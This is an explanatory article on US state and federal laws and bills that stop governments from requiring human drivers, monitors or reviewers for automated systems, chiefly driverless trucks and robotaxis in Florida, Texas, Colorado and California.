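# Laws That Forbid Requiring Human Oversight of Automated Systems

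## What it means to forbid a human-oversight requirement

Governments often require a person to supervise an automated system, for instance by sitting in a self-driving truck or rechecking a computer's refusal of a loan. Some laws prevent a regulator, state or city from imposing such a requirement. The clearest examples are laws on driverless vehicles, but some stock-market rules have a similar aim, and legislators have written bills on artificial intelligence that would block human-review rules.

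The Kentucky Legislature's *Use of fully autonomous vehicle permissible* (2024) contains an ordinary human-oversight requirement. From July 15, 2024 to July 31, 2026, any self-driving truck with a declared weight above 62,000 pounds, including its trailer, had to carry a properly licensed human driver to monitor it and intervene if necessary. By contrast, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) lets fully autonomous vehicles operate without a licensed human operator and forbids cities and counties from adding their own requirements. Trucking companies in Florida may still choose to use human drivers, but local governments cannot require them to.

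An *oversight requirement* is a legal duty to have a person drive, monitor, approve or review what an automated system does. An *anti-mandate law* stops a public body from imposing an oversight requirement. Companies may still choose to use human oversight.

### What the person is there to do

"Human oversight" covers jobs that have little in common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the many roles a person might fill alongside an algorithm, partly to help regulators choose among them.

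The most familiar overseer is a person on board the vehicle. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026), which never became law, would have required someone with the right commercial license to be in the cab of any commercial truck rated at 26,001 pounds or more. That person would have had to watch how the truck drove and step in to prevent illegal or unsafe driving. They would have had to sit in the driver's seat if the truck carried hazardous materials, but could apparently have sat in the passenger seat with ordinary freight.

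The supervisor can also work remotely. The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a U.S. Congress bill on self-driving trucks, defines two remote jobs. A *remote driver* can operate the vehicle without sitting at its wheel and pedals. A *remote assistant* only gives the system information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot interpret, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and the system keeps driving. A duty to provide remote drivers is much heavier than a duty to provide remote assistants, because someone has to be able to take control.

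Outside transport, the person overseeing an automated system more often checks its decisions. A rule may require approval before a decision takes effect. For example, an official may have to sign a refusal of benefits drafted by software before it is sent. Or the rule may require review afterward. European law gives people a right to obtain human intervention in some automated decisions that significantly affect them, though Tech Policy Press points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

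Some laws give a person little power over an automated system beyond stopping it. For example, a law California enacted in 2024 requires manufacturers to continuously monitor every autonomous vehicle on the road and to designate a remote human operator who can immobilize a vehicle, according to Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024).

A state can allow vehicles to operate without a driver and still require that a person be reachable by phone. Before anyone runs a driverless vehicle in Kentucky, state police must receive a plan that explains, among other things, how to reach a "fleet support specialist" who is available while the vehicle operates. This duty falls just outside the definition of an oversight requirement because the specialist need not drive, monitor, approve or review anything.

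Two terms distinguish these roles by timing. A *human in the loop* is a person whose approval the system needs before it acts. A *human on the loop* watches the system act and can intervene. Kentucky's truck driver was on the loop, since the truck did not wait for permission to change lanes. Someone who reviews a decision after it has taken effect is neither. Usage varies, though. Tech Policy Press classes the European right as "human in the loop", and Crootof and colleagues use the phrase for a wide range of arrangements in which people and algorithms decide together. This looseness may matter in practice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that British and European law concentrates on certain set-ups, which may not achieve what lawmakers want.

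Vehicle laws have a further vocabulary, which they take from the standards body SAE International. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software able to do the whole driving task on a sustained basis, at least under set conditions. SAE grades these systems:

- At **Level 3** a person must take over on request. The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on vehicle safety standards, uses the term "fallback-ready user" for this person, who must be qualified to drive and receptive to the system's request. The system in turn must give enough warning for a safe handover.
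- At **Level 4** no person is needed under set conditions, such as a mapped city in fair weather. If those conditions end, the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop.
- At **Level 5** no person is needed under any conditions.

The levels matter because a Level 3 system still needs a human driver. A law allowing Level 3 cars to run without one would make no engineering sense, and drafters have mostly avoided this. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, for example, would let only Level 4 and Level 5 trucks run without a driver.

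### Five legal forms

An anti-mandate law binds different governments depending on who enacts it. *Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. In the United States, federal law can preempt state law, and a state can usually preempt its cities' ordinances. Legislators sometimes state in the law that it preempts others. When they don't, a court has to decide whether the two laws conflict.

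The mildest form of these laws permits a system to operate without a person. Kentucky's statute lets a person run a fully autonomous vehicle with no human driver, provided among other things that the vehicle can reach a safe, stopped condition if its driving system fails. Police and other officials can then no longer treat an empty driver's seat as an offense in itself, but the legislature can still require human oversight. It does so for heavy trucks in the next subsection, and a bill introduced in January 2026 would have gone further by banning fully autonomous vehicles of any type that requires a commercially licensed operator (BillTrack50, 2026).

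When a higher government merely permits a system to run without human oversight, it is less clear whether a lower government can still require that oversight. Suppose Congress permits trucks to run without a driver while a state requires one. A carrier can obey both laws by hiring a driver, so the laws don't directly contradict each other. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant to give carriers a right that states must respect, or only to remove federal obstacles. The AMERICA DRIVES Act puts its permission under a heading about preemption of state laws requiring a human occupant, apparently to address this question.

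Other clauses govern how courts and officials interpret older law. Traffic codes impose many duties on "the driver", and a court could read one of these to imply that every vehicle must have a human driver. Florida's statute bars courts and officials from construing the state's existing traffic laws to require a licensed human operator. The clause makes an exception for anything "otherwise provided by law", so it would not override a later statute that plainly required a driver.

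A bar on agencies blocks rules before they are written. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) prohibits state agencies from imposing a regulation that discriminates against automated vehicles or the people who operate them. The act took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220* (2025). It would probably prohibit an agency rule that required a human in every automated truck, though an agency could argue that such a rule doesn't discriminate, because every other truck on the road already has a human in it. The legislature also kept a way to require human drivers. A company needs an authorization from the motor vehicle department to carry goods or passengers commercially without one, and if the department suspends the authorization, the company must use a human driver again.

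The same act restricts Texas cities and counties more tightly, barring them from imposing any "franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles, discriminatory or not. A Texas city council therefore could not require human monitors in robotaxis. Congress can impose the same kind of bar on the states.

The remaining form is a rule that gives a legal advantage to systems in which no person intervenes. The standard example is Regulation NMS, a set of US stock-trading rules adopted in 2005. It protected a venue's quotes against worse-priced trades elsewhere only if the venue executed orders against those quotes automatically. Such a rule binds exchanges and brokers. A venue could keep human traders in the path of an order, but its quotes would then lose that protection.

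Only some of these forms are anti-mandate laws in the strict sense. The bars on agencies and cities plainly are. A clause on reading older law qualifies only narrowly, because it stops courts and officials from finding a requirement in existing law but does not restrict new law. A permission qualifies when the body that wants to impose the requirement cannot override it. The trading rule does not qualify, because it takes no power away from any regulator. It is still relevant, and in one respect it is the harshest form, because it penalizes the use of a human, while the others only remove the duty to have one.

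### Hard cases

Before 2024, Kentucky law had "kind of been silent" on whether driverless vehicles were allowed, the sponsor of the state's bill told Autonomous Vehicle International. An agency with broad enough powers could still have required a driver, and a court might have found such a requirement in the old traffic code. So a law with no provision on the subject is not an anti-mandate law, even if a company running driverless trucks would notice no difference between the two until an agency or court required a driver.

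A veto of a human-oversight requirement can easily be mistaken for a law forbidding one. Colorado's bill requiring a licensed person in the cab of automated commercial vehicles passed the House by 59 votes to 4 and the Senate by 27 to 8, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 28, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). Polis argued that the bill would keep the state from deploying technology that could make roads safer, and he had vetoed a similar bill the year before, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. For a trucking company, the result looks much like Florida's, but it is legally quite different because the veto took no power from anyone. Colorado's legislators were free to pass the requirement again after the first veto, and they did.

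Vetoing a human-oversight requirement leaves government free to impose one later. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two nearly identical bills in successive years that would have required a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes later rules that require manufacturers of heavy vehicles to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver before starting driverless tests. A law forbidding agencies to require human oversight could have prevented that requirement. In the autumn of 2026, the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed an ordinance that would have put human monitors in the driver's seats of robotaxis, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026), but the council keeps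 whatever authority it had before.

Bans on requiring a steering wheel are more of a borderline case. Part of the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in February 2026, covers vehicles designed to run only without a driver. If passengers can command such a vehicle to stop safely and can then get out, federal safety standards could not require manual controls that serve only a human driver. Vehicles that carry only goods would not need the stop command. A House panel advanced the bill within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

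The clause on controls bans requirements for equipment. Under that clause, a state could still require a trained attendant to ride along and use the stop command, and a separate part of the bill leaves state authority over traffic laws unchanged. So the ban is not an anti-mandate law under the definition above, but it does limit what an oversight requirement could achieve. An attendant cannot steer a vehicle that has no steering wheel, so if a state later wanted something like Kentucky's truck rule, part of the fleet could not comply.

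The most contestable case is a general bar on AI regulation. A federal law might stop states from enforcing any rule aimed at AI systems, as in the moratorium that Congress debated in 2025. Even if it never mentioned human review, such a law would override a state's requirement that a person check automated decisions about jobs or insurance, along with requirements on disclosure, testing and much else. One could object that calling this an anti-mandate law stretches the term, since its drafters may have had no view about human reviewers.

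A general bar on AI rules forbids human-oversight requirements even if it never mentions them. Florida's bar on local rules covers taxes, fees and any "other requirement", and the Texas bar on city regulation does not mention human drivers, yet both are about as clear as examples get. The definition depends on what a public body may no longer do, whatever lawmakers intended. Their purpose matters more in judging the law, because the case for a general bar may rest on the cost of fifty sets of state rules and not on whether human reviewers are useful. The reach of such a bar also depends on its exceptions. A bar that exempted laws of general application would leave in place a rule that a doctor must sign every denial of treatment, since that rule would apply whether or not a computer had drafted the denial.

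## State laws on driverless vehicles

Florida and Texas have the clearest laws against requiring human oversight of driverless vehicles. Florida's is section 316.85 of its statutes, and Texas's is subchapter J of chapter 545 of its Transportation Code. The two overlap heavily, but only Texas's has a clause aimed at state agencies, and only Florida's expressly forbids courts from reading a human-operator requirement into the state's traffic laws.

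| What the clause does | Florida | Texas | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waives the licensed human operator "notwithstanding any other law" | 316.85(1) | 545.454(c) | Permission that overrides other law |
| Lets a vehicle run with no human operator aboard | 316.85(2) | 545.455(a) | Permission |
| Makes the driving system the legal operator | 316.85(3)(a) | 545.454(a) | Rule for reading other law |
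| Stops courts from reading a licensed human into traffic law | 316.85(3)(b) | None | Rule for reading other law |
| Restricts state agencies | None | 545.452(a) | Bar on agencies |
| Restricts cities and counties | 316.85(6) | 545.452(b) | Bar on local governments |

### Florida's clauses

The phrase "notwithstanding any other law" makes Florida's waiver much harder to get around than an ordinary permission. If a Florida agency required driverless taxis to carry licensed operators, it would have to rely on some other Florida law for its authority, and subsection (1) would override that law.

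The waiver covers only fully autonomous vehicles. For less capable ones Florida keeps a person on board. When the driving system fails, the vehicle must alert a licensed operator inside it, then either make that person take control or bring itself to a safe stop. (The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026), a failed bill discussed below, reprints this rule.)

Subsection (3) deals with the many traffic rules that impose duties on an "operator". Florida's earlier law, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), let a person with a valid driver license operate an autonomous vehicle and treated whoever switched on the technology as its operator. A 2019 act made the driving system itself the operator and exempted fully autonomous vehicles from duties that software cannot perform, such as giving information and rendering aid after a crash. The act passed the Senate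 37–0 and the House 110–0, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 311* (2019). Under the Florida Senate's *322.015 Exemption* (2025), the state's driver-licensing chapter also no longer applies when a fully autonomous vehicle drives itself without a human operator.

Under subsection (3), traffic law is not to be read as requiring a licensed human unless "otherwise provided by law". This exception is odd because the waiver in subsection (1) overrides every other law. If an old statute plainly required a licensed operator in every taxi, subsection (3) would let a court apply it, but subsection (1) would still override it for fully autonomous taxis. Subsection (3) therefore seems useful mainly as a backstop if a court interprets the waiver narrowly.

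Florida also allows a vehicle with a teleoperation system to run with nobody inside while a human operates it remotely, provided that person is in the United States and holds a license from a U.S. jurisdiction. These conditions apply only to companies that choose remote driving, so they do not amount to a requirement for human oversight.

Subsection (6) bars local requirements broadly enough that a Florida city cannot require a monitor, whether in the car or watching a screen in an office. It does let airports and seaports charge reasonable fees and decide where vehicles wait. The Florida Senate's text has no matching bar on state agencies. Subsection (1) would still prevent an agency from requiring a licensed operator, and subsection (2) would prevent it from requiring a human operator on board. An agency with broad enough powers could perhaps still require a remote monitor who does not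 operate the vehicle.

### Texas after the 2025 amendments

Since September 2025, Texas law has restricted cities much more than state agencies. The original 2017 law, reproduced in Justia's *Exclusive Regulation of the Operation of Automated Motor Vehicles* (2023), barred both from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 545.452* (2026) contains the current text, which keeps that total bar for cities but prohibits agencies only from imposing discriminatory regulations. The 2025 act in this respect weakened Texas's anti-mandate law.

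The weakening probably makes little difference to rules requiring human drivers. A rule requiring a human in every truck would be very unlikely to survive section 545.454(c), even if it counted as non-discriminatory. Under that clause, an automated vehicle needs no licensed human driver while its system is engaged, regardless of any other law. As in Florida, it is less clear whether the state's law would forbid a rule requiring remote monitors. Such a rule would not require a driver, but a company could call it discriminatory because ordinary trucks do not need remote monitors.

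Texas cities have little power over driverless vehicles. When Cruise was running driverless taxis in Austin, the city's transportation department logged 33 complaints in less than three months, including one about two cars that pulled out in front of emergency vehicles. The department's interim director had already written in a memo that Texas cities "cannot regulate autonomous vehicles", The Texas Tribune reported. Robert Nichols, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, recalled that car manufacturers had asked for legislation because they wanted to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Texas. Cities keep some indirect influence over freight. Automated trucks must follow local rules on commercial vehicles, except those that by their nature apply only to a human driver, so they would presumably still have to follow a city's truck routes.

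The 2025 act also created the state authorization for commercial driverless operation. In form, Texas now has an oversight requirement for commercial vehicles, and a company escapes it by filing the right papers. An applicant states that its vehicles:

- can obey traffic law
- carry a recording device
- have a driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a safe stop if the system fails
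- have registration, title and insurance

The company also certifies that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. The motor vehicle department must approve a complete application, so it could not withhold approval until a company had driven for a year with safety drivers. The authorization is free and never expires, and people who own a driverless car for personal use don't need one, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

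The department's rules took effect on February 27, 2026, and companies needed an authorization starting May 28. Operating commercially with neither an authorization nor a human driver is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. A company that lost its authorization might argue that the waiver in section 545.454(c) still excused it from hiring a driver. A court would probably reject that argument, because the offense would then cover almost no conduct.

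The act also sets out how the department can take an authorization away. When it finds that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, it must first send a notice and allow a reasonable time for repairs. If the company certifies that it has fixed the problem, the process ends. Otherwise, the department suspends, revokes or cancels the authorization, or restricts how the vehicle may operate. The company can then ask for a review and after that a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the department's final determination, the company automatically gets its authorization back. When a company fails to update its documents, however, the department may suspend its authorization immediately, which can put human drivers back in its fleet sooner than a safety finding would.

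The threshold for danger is also high, because the vehicle's operation must have caused serious bodily injury or be likely to cause it. In June 2026 the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles opened a public complaint process for serious safety concerns, which it announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). It has warned that it is unlikely to take administrative action over anything below that threshold. A robotaxi that only blocks a street would probably not qualify, and the city has no power to regulate it.

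The act doesn't list the restrictions that the department may impose after a failed repair, so the department could conceivably require safety drivers in a particular company's fleet. That would be an oversight requirement, but the department would have to justify it with evidence about that company's vehicles and could not apply it to the whole industry.

### Other wording, and a count of states

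Iowa allows a "driverless-capable vehicle" to operate without a conventional human driver on board only if it can reach a safe stop when its system malfunctions, can obey Iowa's traffic laws, and has its manufacturer's certification that it meets federal safety standards. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2673* (2026), a bill to amend this law, reproduces the current text. An official who doubts that a system can obey traffic law therefore has a legal basis for objecting to its use without a driver on board.

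Colorado's "safe harbor" clause lets a person use an automated driving system that can comply with every state and federal law that applies to what the system is doing. The law doesn't mention drivers, but companies treat the clause as permission to run without one. Unlike the clauses in Florida's and Texas's laws, it doesn't override other law. If another Colorado law required a person in the cab, a driverless truck could not comply and would fall outside the safe harbor.

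Two states require human oversight of driverless vehicles, but only for a fixed initial period. Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle for the first six months of a company's program. Kansas requires one for the first twelve months, except in vehicles that carry no people or have no manual controls.

The best count comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Its table *Highly automated vehicles* (July 2026) lists 28 states that allow some deployment of highly automated vehicles, meaning use beyond testing. In 23 of them, at least some of these vehicles can operate without a licensed driver, or without an operator on board. The other five are Arkansas and Kansas, with their starting periods; Colorado and Montana, whose laws don't address the point; and Virginia, which allows only a pilot program for the crash-absorbing trucks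 that protect road crews.

That figure of 23 depends on how some states are classified. It includes Louisiana, whose law covers only commercial vehicles, and Michigan, where IIHS notes only that a licensed driver "appears" unnecessary. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a memo for Connecticut's legislature, lists Michigan as a testing state. *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026), by the policy tracker MultiState, counted 26 states that allowed full deployment in April but did not separate out those that require a driver at first.

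The 23 states also differ in what they waive. According to IIHS, 13, including Florida and Texas, do not require a licensed driver at all. The other ten do not require a driver or operator *in the vehicle*, which could leave room to require a remote one. The table does not show whether a state bars its agencies and cities from adding their own requirements. The number of states with an anti-mandate law in the strict sense could therefore be well below 23.

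### Colorado's two vetoed bills

Colorado's legislature has twice passed bills to require a person in the cab of automated trucks. The first passed the House 55–9 and the Senate 27–8 in 2025, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 29 of that year. The second, House Bill 26-1286, passed in 2026 by a wider margin in the House and the same vote in the Senate.

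The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 bill set a penalty for running a heavy automated truck without a licensed person in the cab. The penalty was $1,000 for a first conviction and doubled with each one after that, so a third would have cost $4,000. Each conviction also carried a $150 surcharge. The starting penalty is small compared with a driver's wages, but the doubling would soon have been ruinous for a carrier that ran trucks this way every day.

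The requirement would have expired on September 1, 2031 unless legislators renewed it. By November 1, 2030, the chief of the state patrol was to analyze its effects on highway safety and recommend whether to keep it. Because no heavy truck could legally have run driverless on a Colorado highway while the requirement was in force, the patrol would have had to rely on other states' data to compare driverless trucks with supervised ones.

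Governor Polis vetoed the bill, although the summary on the Colorado General Assembly's web page calls it "the act" and says it describes the bill "as enacted". The bill history on the same page records the veto, and *Transportation and Motor Vehicles* (O'Connor, 2026), the legislative staff's review of the session, confirms it. Both chambers had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the session had ended before Polis acted.

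Polis based his safety argument in 2026 on the claim that human error is the leading cause of crashes, as Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026) reported. His office had suggested that the bill require a person only for certain vehicles, such as oversized vehicles, school buses and those carrying hazardous materials, but legislators refused, according to Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026).

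As another reason for his 2025 veto, Polis wrote that "No other state has such a mandate" (quoted in Truck Driver News' *Self-Driving Trucks*). Kentucky had one at the time, though it was temporary and covered only the heaviest trucks. In a May 11, 2026 letter to a Colorado senate committee, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) similarly wrote that no state authorizing deployment required a human observer to remain in the vehicle. Kentucky's rule still had more than two months to run.

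Polis also pointed to a task force of state agencies that has reviewed automated-vehicle tests since 2017. By the time of the first veto, it had considered only six requests, two of them from the state's own transportation department. There might be so few because the safe-harbor law lets a company start driving without this review if its system can already comply with every applicable law. The review appears to be for systems that cannot yet do so, which makes the task force a poor substitute for a rule on trucks whose makers say they are ready.

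Polis's 2025 letter praised, among other examples, the driverless crash-absorbing trucks that Colorado uses to protect road crews. This may have had some effect on the second bill, in 2026, which exempted such trucks.

### California's truck rules

The main obstacle to driverless trucks in California was a Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rule that prohibited autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads, even for testing. *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs* (Lockridge, 2024) described the ban and developers' move to states such as Texas. In 2023, the legislature passed the first of the two operator bills that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the Teamsters union supported it. The bill would have required a human in trucks that could not yet legally operate in California, so its practical effect would have been to limit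 what the DMV could allow once it lifted its ban.

The DMV lifted the ban on April 28, 2026. Manufacturers now get permits in stages, first to test with a driver, then to test without one, and then to deploy, but heavy passenger vehicles such as buses are still generally prohibited, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Aurora and Kodiak were among the first truck developers to receive testing permits (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, August 2026). Their trucks must have a safety driver behind the wheel and may not be tested on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless that is the direct route, according to The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*.

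The Teamsters had promised to fight the rules, and on August 5, 2026 they sued in Alameda County. The union fears for more than 200,000 driving jobs, but its legal claims are mostly about procedure. California agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment before adopting a "major" regulation. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reported that the DMV estimated the cost of its rules at $5.8 million, which kept them below the threshold. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, and almost $576 million including indirect costs. Most of that is spending by truck developers on buildings, vehicles, technicians and test drivers. The union thus argues that the rules are major because they would attract so much investment.

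The union wants the court to set the rules aside and order the assessment. If it wins, the old ban would presumably return, at least for a time, and restrict driverless trucks far more than the vetoed bills would have. But the DMV could then do the assessment and adopt the same rules again, so a win would not create a lasting requirement for human drivers. The rules' political future is also uncertain. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the suit as a potential challenge for the state's next governor, who would have to weigh labor's concerns against the technology industry's.

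California legislators have also tried to regulate the people who monitor driverless vehicles remotely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyzes a bill that would require at least one remote driver or remote assistant for every three robotaxis. These staff would have to be in the United States and hold California licenses, and a technician would have to reach the scene of any accident within ten minutes. The bill responds partly to a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis were stranded across the city and officials trying to reach the company spent 53 minutes on hold.

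The staffing ratio would require human oversight even though every vehicle could still drive with nobody in it. It might also be expensive for a robotaxi company, since the bill's author says remote operators are currently responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time. Opponents focused on the ten-minute rule, noting that some California highways go more than 60 miles without an exit. That objection is convincing for trucks on remote highways, but it doesn't apply to the staffing ratio.

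### How a veto differs from an anti-mandate law

A veto stops only one bill, so Newsom's two vetoes left California's DMV free to keep its ban on heavy trucks, and later to lift it, without a legislative vote. A statute worded like Florida's or Texas's would have overridden both the ban and the stage requiring a safety driver for trucks that can drive themselves.

IIHS lists no Minnesota law on automated vehicles, and the Minneapolis council can still try to override the mayor's veto of its robotaxi ordinance or pass a new one (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, 2026). Austin's council can't adopt such an ordinance even unanimously, because Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles.

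An anti-mandate statute is not much stronger than a veto against the state legislature itself, because one legislature generally cannot bind the next. In both Florida and Colorado, supporters of a human-driver rule need a majority in both chambers and either the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The statute also protects companies against agencies, city councils and courts until legislators remove that protection, while a veto protects companies only as long as the governor is willing to repeat it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, could not run for re-election in November 2026, and a new governor could sign the bill he twice vetoed.

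### Bills in Iowa and Florida

In February 2026, Iowa legislators considered two bills, one of which, House File 2375, would have required a licensed human driver in any self-driving vehicle operating commercially. A House subcommittee advanced it, though one member, Brent Siegrist, thought places such as airports might need exceptions (Hanson, 2026, *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills*). In July, IIHS still listed Iowa as a state that does not require a licensed driver on board an automated vehicle.

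The other Iowa bill was close to the compromise that Polis had offered in Colorado. It would have required a conventional human driver only when a driverless-capable vehicle carried hazardous material. An early version also made owners liable for crashes and traffic violations. A car industry lobbyist objected to the liability clause and called the hazardous-material language "extremely vague". The House transportation committee dropped the liability clause and introduced the rest as House File 2673. A violation would have been a simple misdemeanor, with a fine of $105 to $855 and up to 30 days in jail. The vagueness objection seems weak because the bill uses the U.S. transportation secretary's existing list of hazardous materials.

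In Florida, legislators introduced two bills to narrow the waiver in the state's existing anti-mandate statute. The Florida Senate's *SB 1258* (2026) would have required a licensed human operator in any autonomous vehicle delivering commercial goods directly to a home or business. HB 1469 would have required one for all interstate commerce and all transport of passengers or goods for hire, which would have ended driverless taxis in the state. Both bills died in committee on March 13, 2026. The Florida Senate's *SB 1580* (2024), an earlier attempt aimed at heavier vehicles, had also died in committee.

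HB 1469 also had a drafting problem. It would have put the new requirement in section 319.145, which covers vehicle equipment, without amending section 316.85. Florida law would then have required a licensed operator in every driverless taxi while also providing that a fully autonomous vehicle doesn't need one, regardless of any other law. A court might well have applied the newer and more specific rule, but a taxi company would have had a credible argument for ignoring it. SB 1258 avoided the problem by amending section 316.85 itself.

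## Bills in Congress on driverless trucks and cars

Florida and Texas can stop their own agencies and cities from requiring human drivers, but only federal law can stop another state, such as Colorado, from requiring them. This matters most for long-distance trucking, since a driverless truck that is legal for most of its route still needs a person if one state along the way requires one. Members of Congress introduced three relevant bills in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026.

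| | AMERICA DRIVES Act (H.R. 4661) | SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Level 4 and 5 trucks and buses in interstate commerce | Motor vehicles of all kinds with an automated driving system | Level 3, 4 and 5 trucks and buses in interstate commerce |
| People it would require | None | None | A person on board for hazardous cargo, for vehicles mainly carrying minors, and at Level 3 |
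| Likely effect on a state law requiring an operator | Displaces it for interstate trips | Leaves it standing | Leaves it standing unless a federal agency rules against it |

"Trucks and buses" here means what federal law calls commercial motor vehicles. These weigh at least 10,001 pounds, carry many passengers, or transport hazardous materials, according to the law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Most robotaxis don't meet this definition, so the two truck bills would not affect them.

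### The AMERICA DRIVES Act

Representative Vince Fong of California introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025. Its main clause would let Level 4 and Level 5 trucks operate in interstate commerce without a human driver, either on board or remote.

The word "preemption" appears in the bill's long title and in a section heading, but the clause only grants a permission. The heading that would enter the U.S. Code is "ADS-equipped commercial motor vehicle operation", which doesn't mention the states. Courts use titles and headings to help resolve unclear text but don't treat them as commands. A state defending its operator law would therefore argue that Congress had not banned anything. It could add that Congress knows how to write an express ban, since federal trucking law has one for state rules on prices, routes and services.

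A trucking company would reply that a permission can displace state law by implication, and it would have a good precedent in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996). A federal statute provided that national banks in small towns "may" sell insurance, but Florida prohibited most banks from doing so. The Supreme Court held that the permission overrode the state's ban, reasoning that Congress normally would not want states to forbid something it had explicitly allowed. A state that required a driver in every truck would likewise forbid what the AMERICA DRIVES Act allows.

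The state's best answer is probably *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A federal rule had let carmakers choose between two types of seat belt, and the Court still allowed a lawsuit over the type Mazda chose, because keeping that choice open was not a significant aim of the rule. It would be hard for the state to make the same argument about this bill, because its title is about preempting state occupant laws. A court would probably strike down the state law, at least for interstate trips. R Street, a think tank that supports the bill, also treats the permission as preemption.

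The permission has gaps, though. The title refers to laws requiring a human occupant, while the clause mentions only a human driver. A state could require an attendant who cannot drive but can order the truck to stop, and argue that an attendant is not a driver. It could also require remote assistants, whom the bill defines separately from remote drivers and omits from the permission. A truck hauling gravel between two Colorado towns might not be in interstate commerce, in which case Colorado could still require a driver in it.

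A second clause in the AMERICA DRIVES Act would bar the U.S. Secretary of Transportation from issuing a regulation that "unduly burdens" companies running automated trucks or that discriminates against those trucks. The permission would already prevent the secretary from requiring a driver, so this clause matters for lighter duties, such as a minimum number of remote assistants. The word "unduly" would let the secretary defend a staffing rule by showing that its safety benefits justified its cost. The ban on discrimination could be harder to satisfy, because no ordinary truck needs a remote assistant. The secretary might respond that an ordinary truck has a driver to deal with the same problems.

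The bill would also make a federal agency's current position harder to reverse. In 2018, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, interpreted its rules as not requiring a human driver, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). FMCSA could withdraw that interpretation on its own, but changing a statute would require Congress.

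The 2018 interpretation also left in place many rules that make sense only for human drivers, including drug tests, commercial licenses and limits on working hours. The AMERICA DRIVES Act would give the secretary until September 30, 2027 to clarify that such rules do not apply to a truck driving itself with nobody on board.

One of the remaining rules unintentionally comes close to requiring a person on board. Whenever a truck stops on a highway, someone must put warning devices, such as reflective triangles, on the road, which is impossible if the truck is empty. Sidley notes that this problem has led to extensive proceedings at FMCSA and to litigation. Both truck bills would allow a warning beacon on the cab instead.

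### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in February 2026, would mainly regulate what manufacturers may build and sell. A manufacturer would need a *safety case* before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury, and explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians, obeys state and local traffic law and recognizes conditions it wasn't designed for. The manufacturer would not need the government's approval first, but would have to hand over the safety case on request.

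The bill's ban on requiring manual controls limits federal safety standards. A separate clause limits state laws in two ways. A state could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making or selling automated vehicles or introducing them into interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. A state also could not require manufacturers to report crash information to it. The clause does not mention drivers or operators.

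Suppose Colorado's next governor signed a bill like the two that Governor Polis vetoed, and a trucking company challenged it under this clause. The company's first difficulty would be that the clause protects whoever makes and sells the truck, while Colorado's requirement would apply to whoever runs it and would still allow the sale of any automated truck.

The company might argue that the requirement prohibits sales "in part", since hardly anyone in Colorado would buy a truck with no room for a person. But many state laws make a vehicle less attractive to buyers. The bill expressly preserves state authority over registration and insurance, either of which could deter buyers, so a court would be unlikely to treat every loss of sales as a prohibition.

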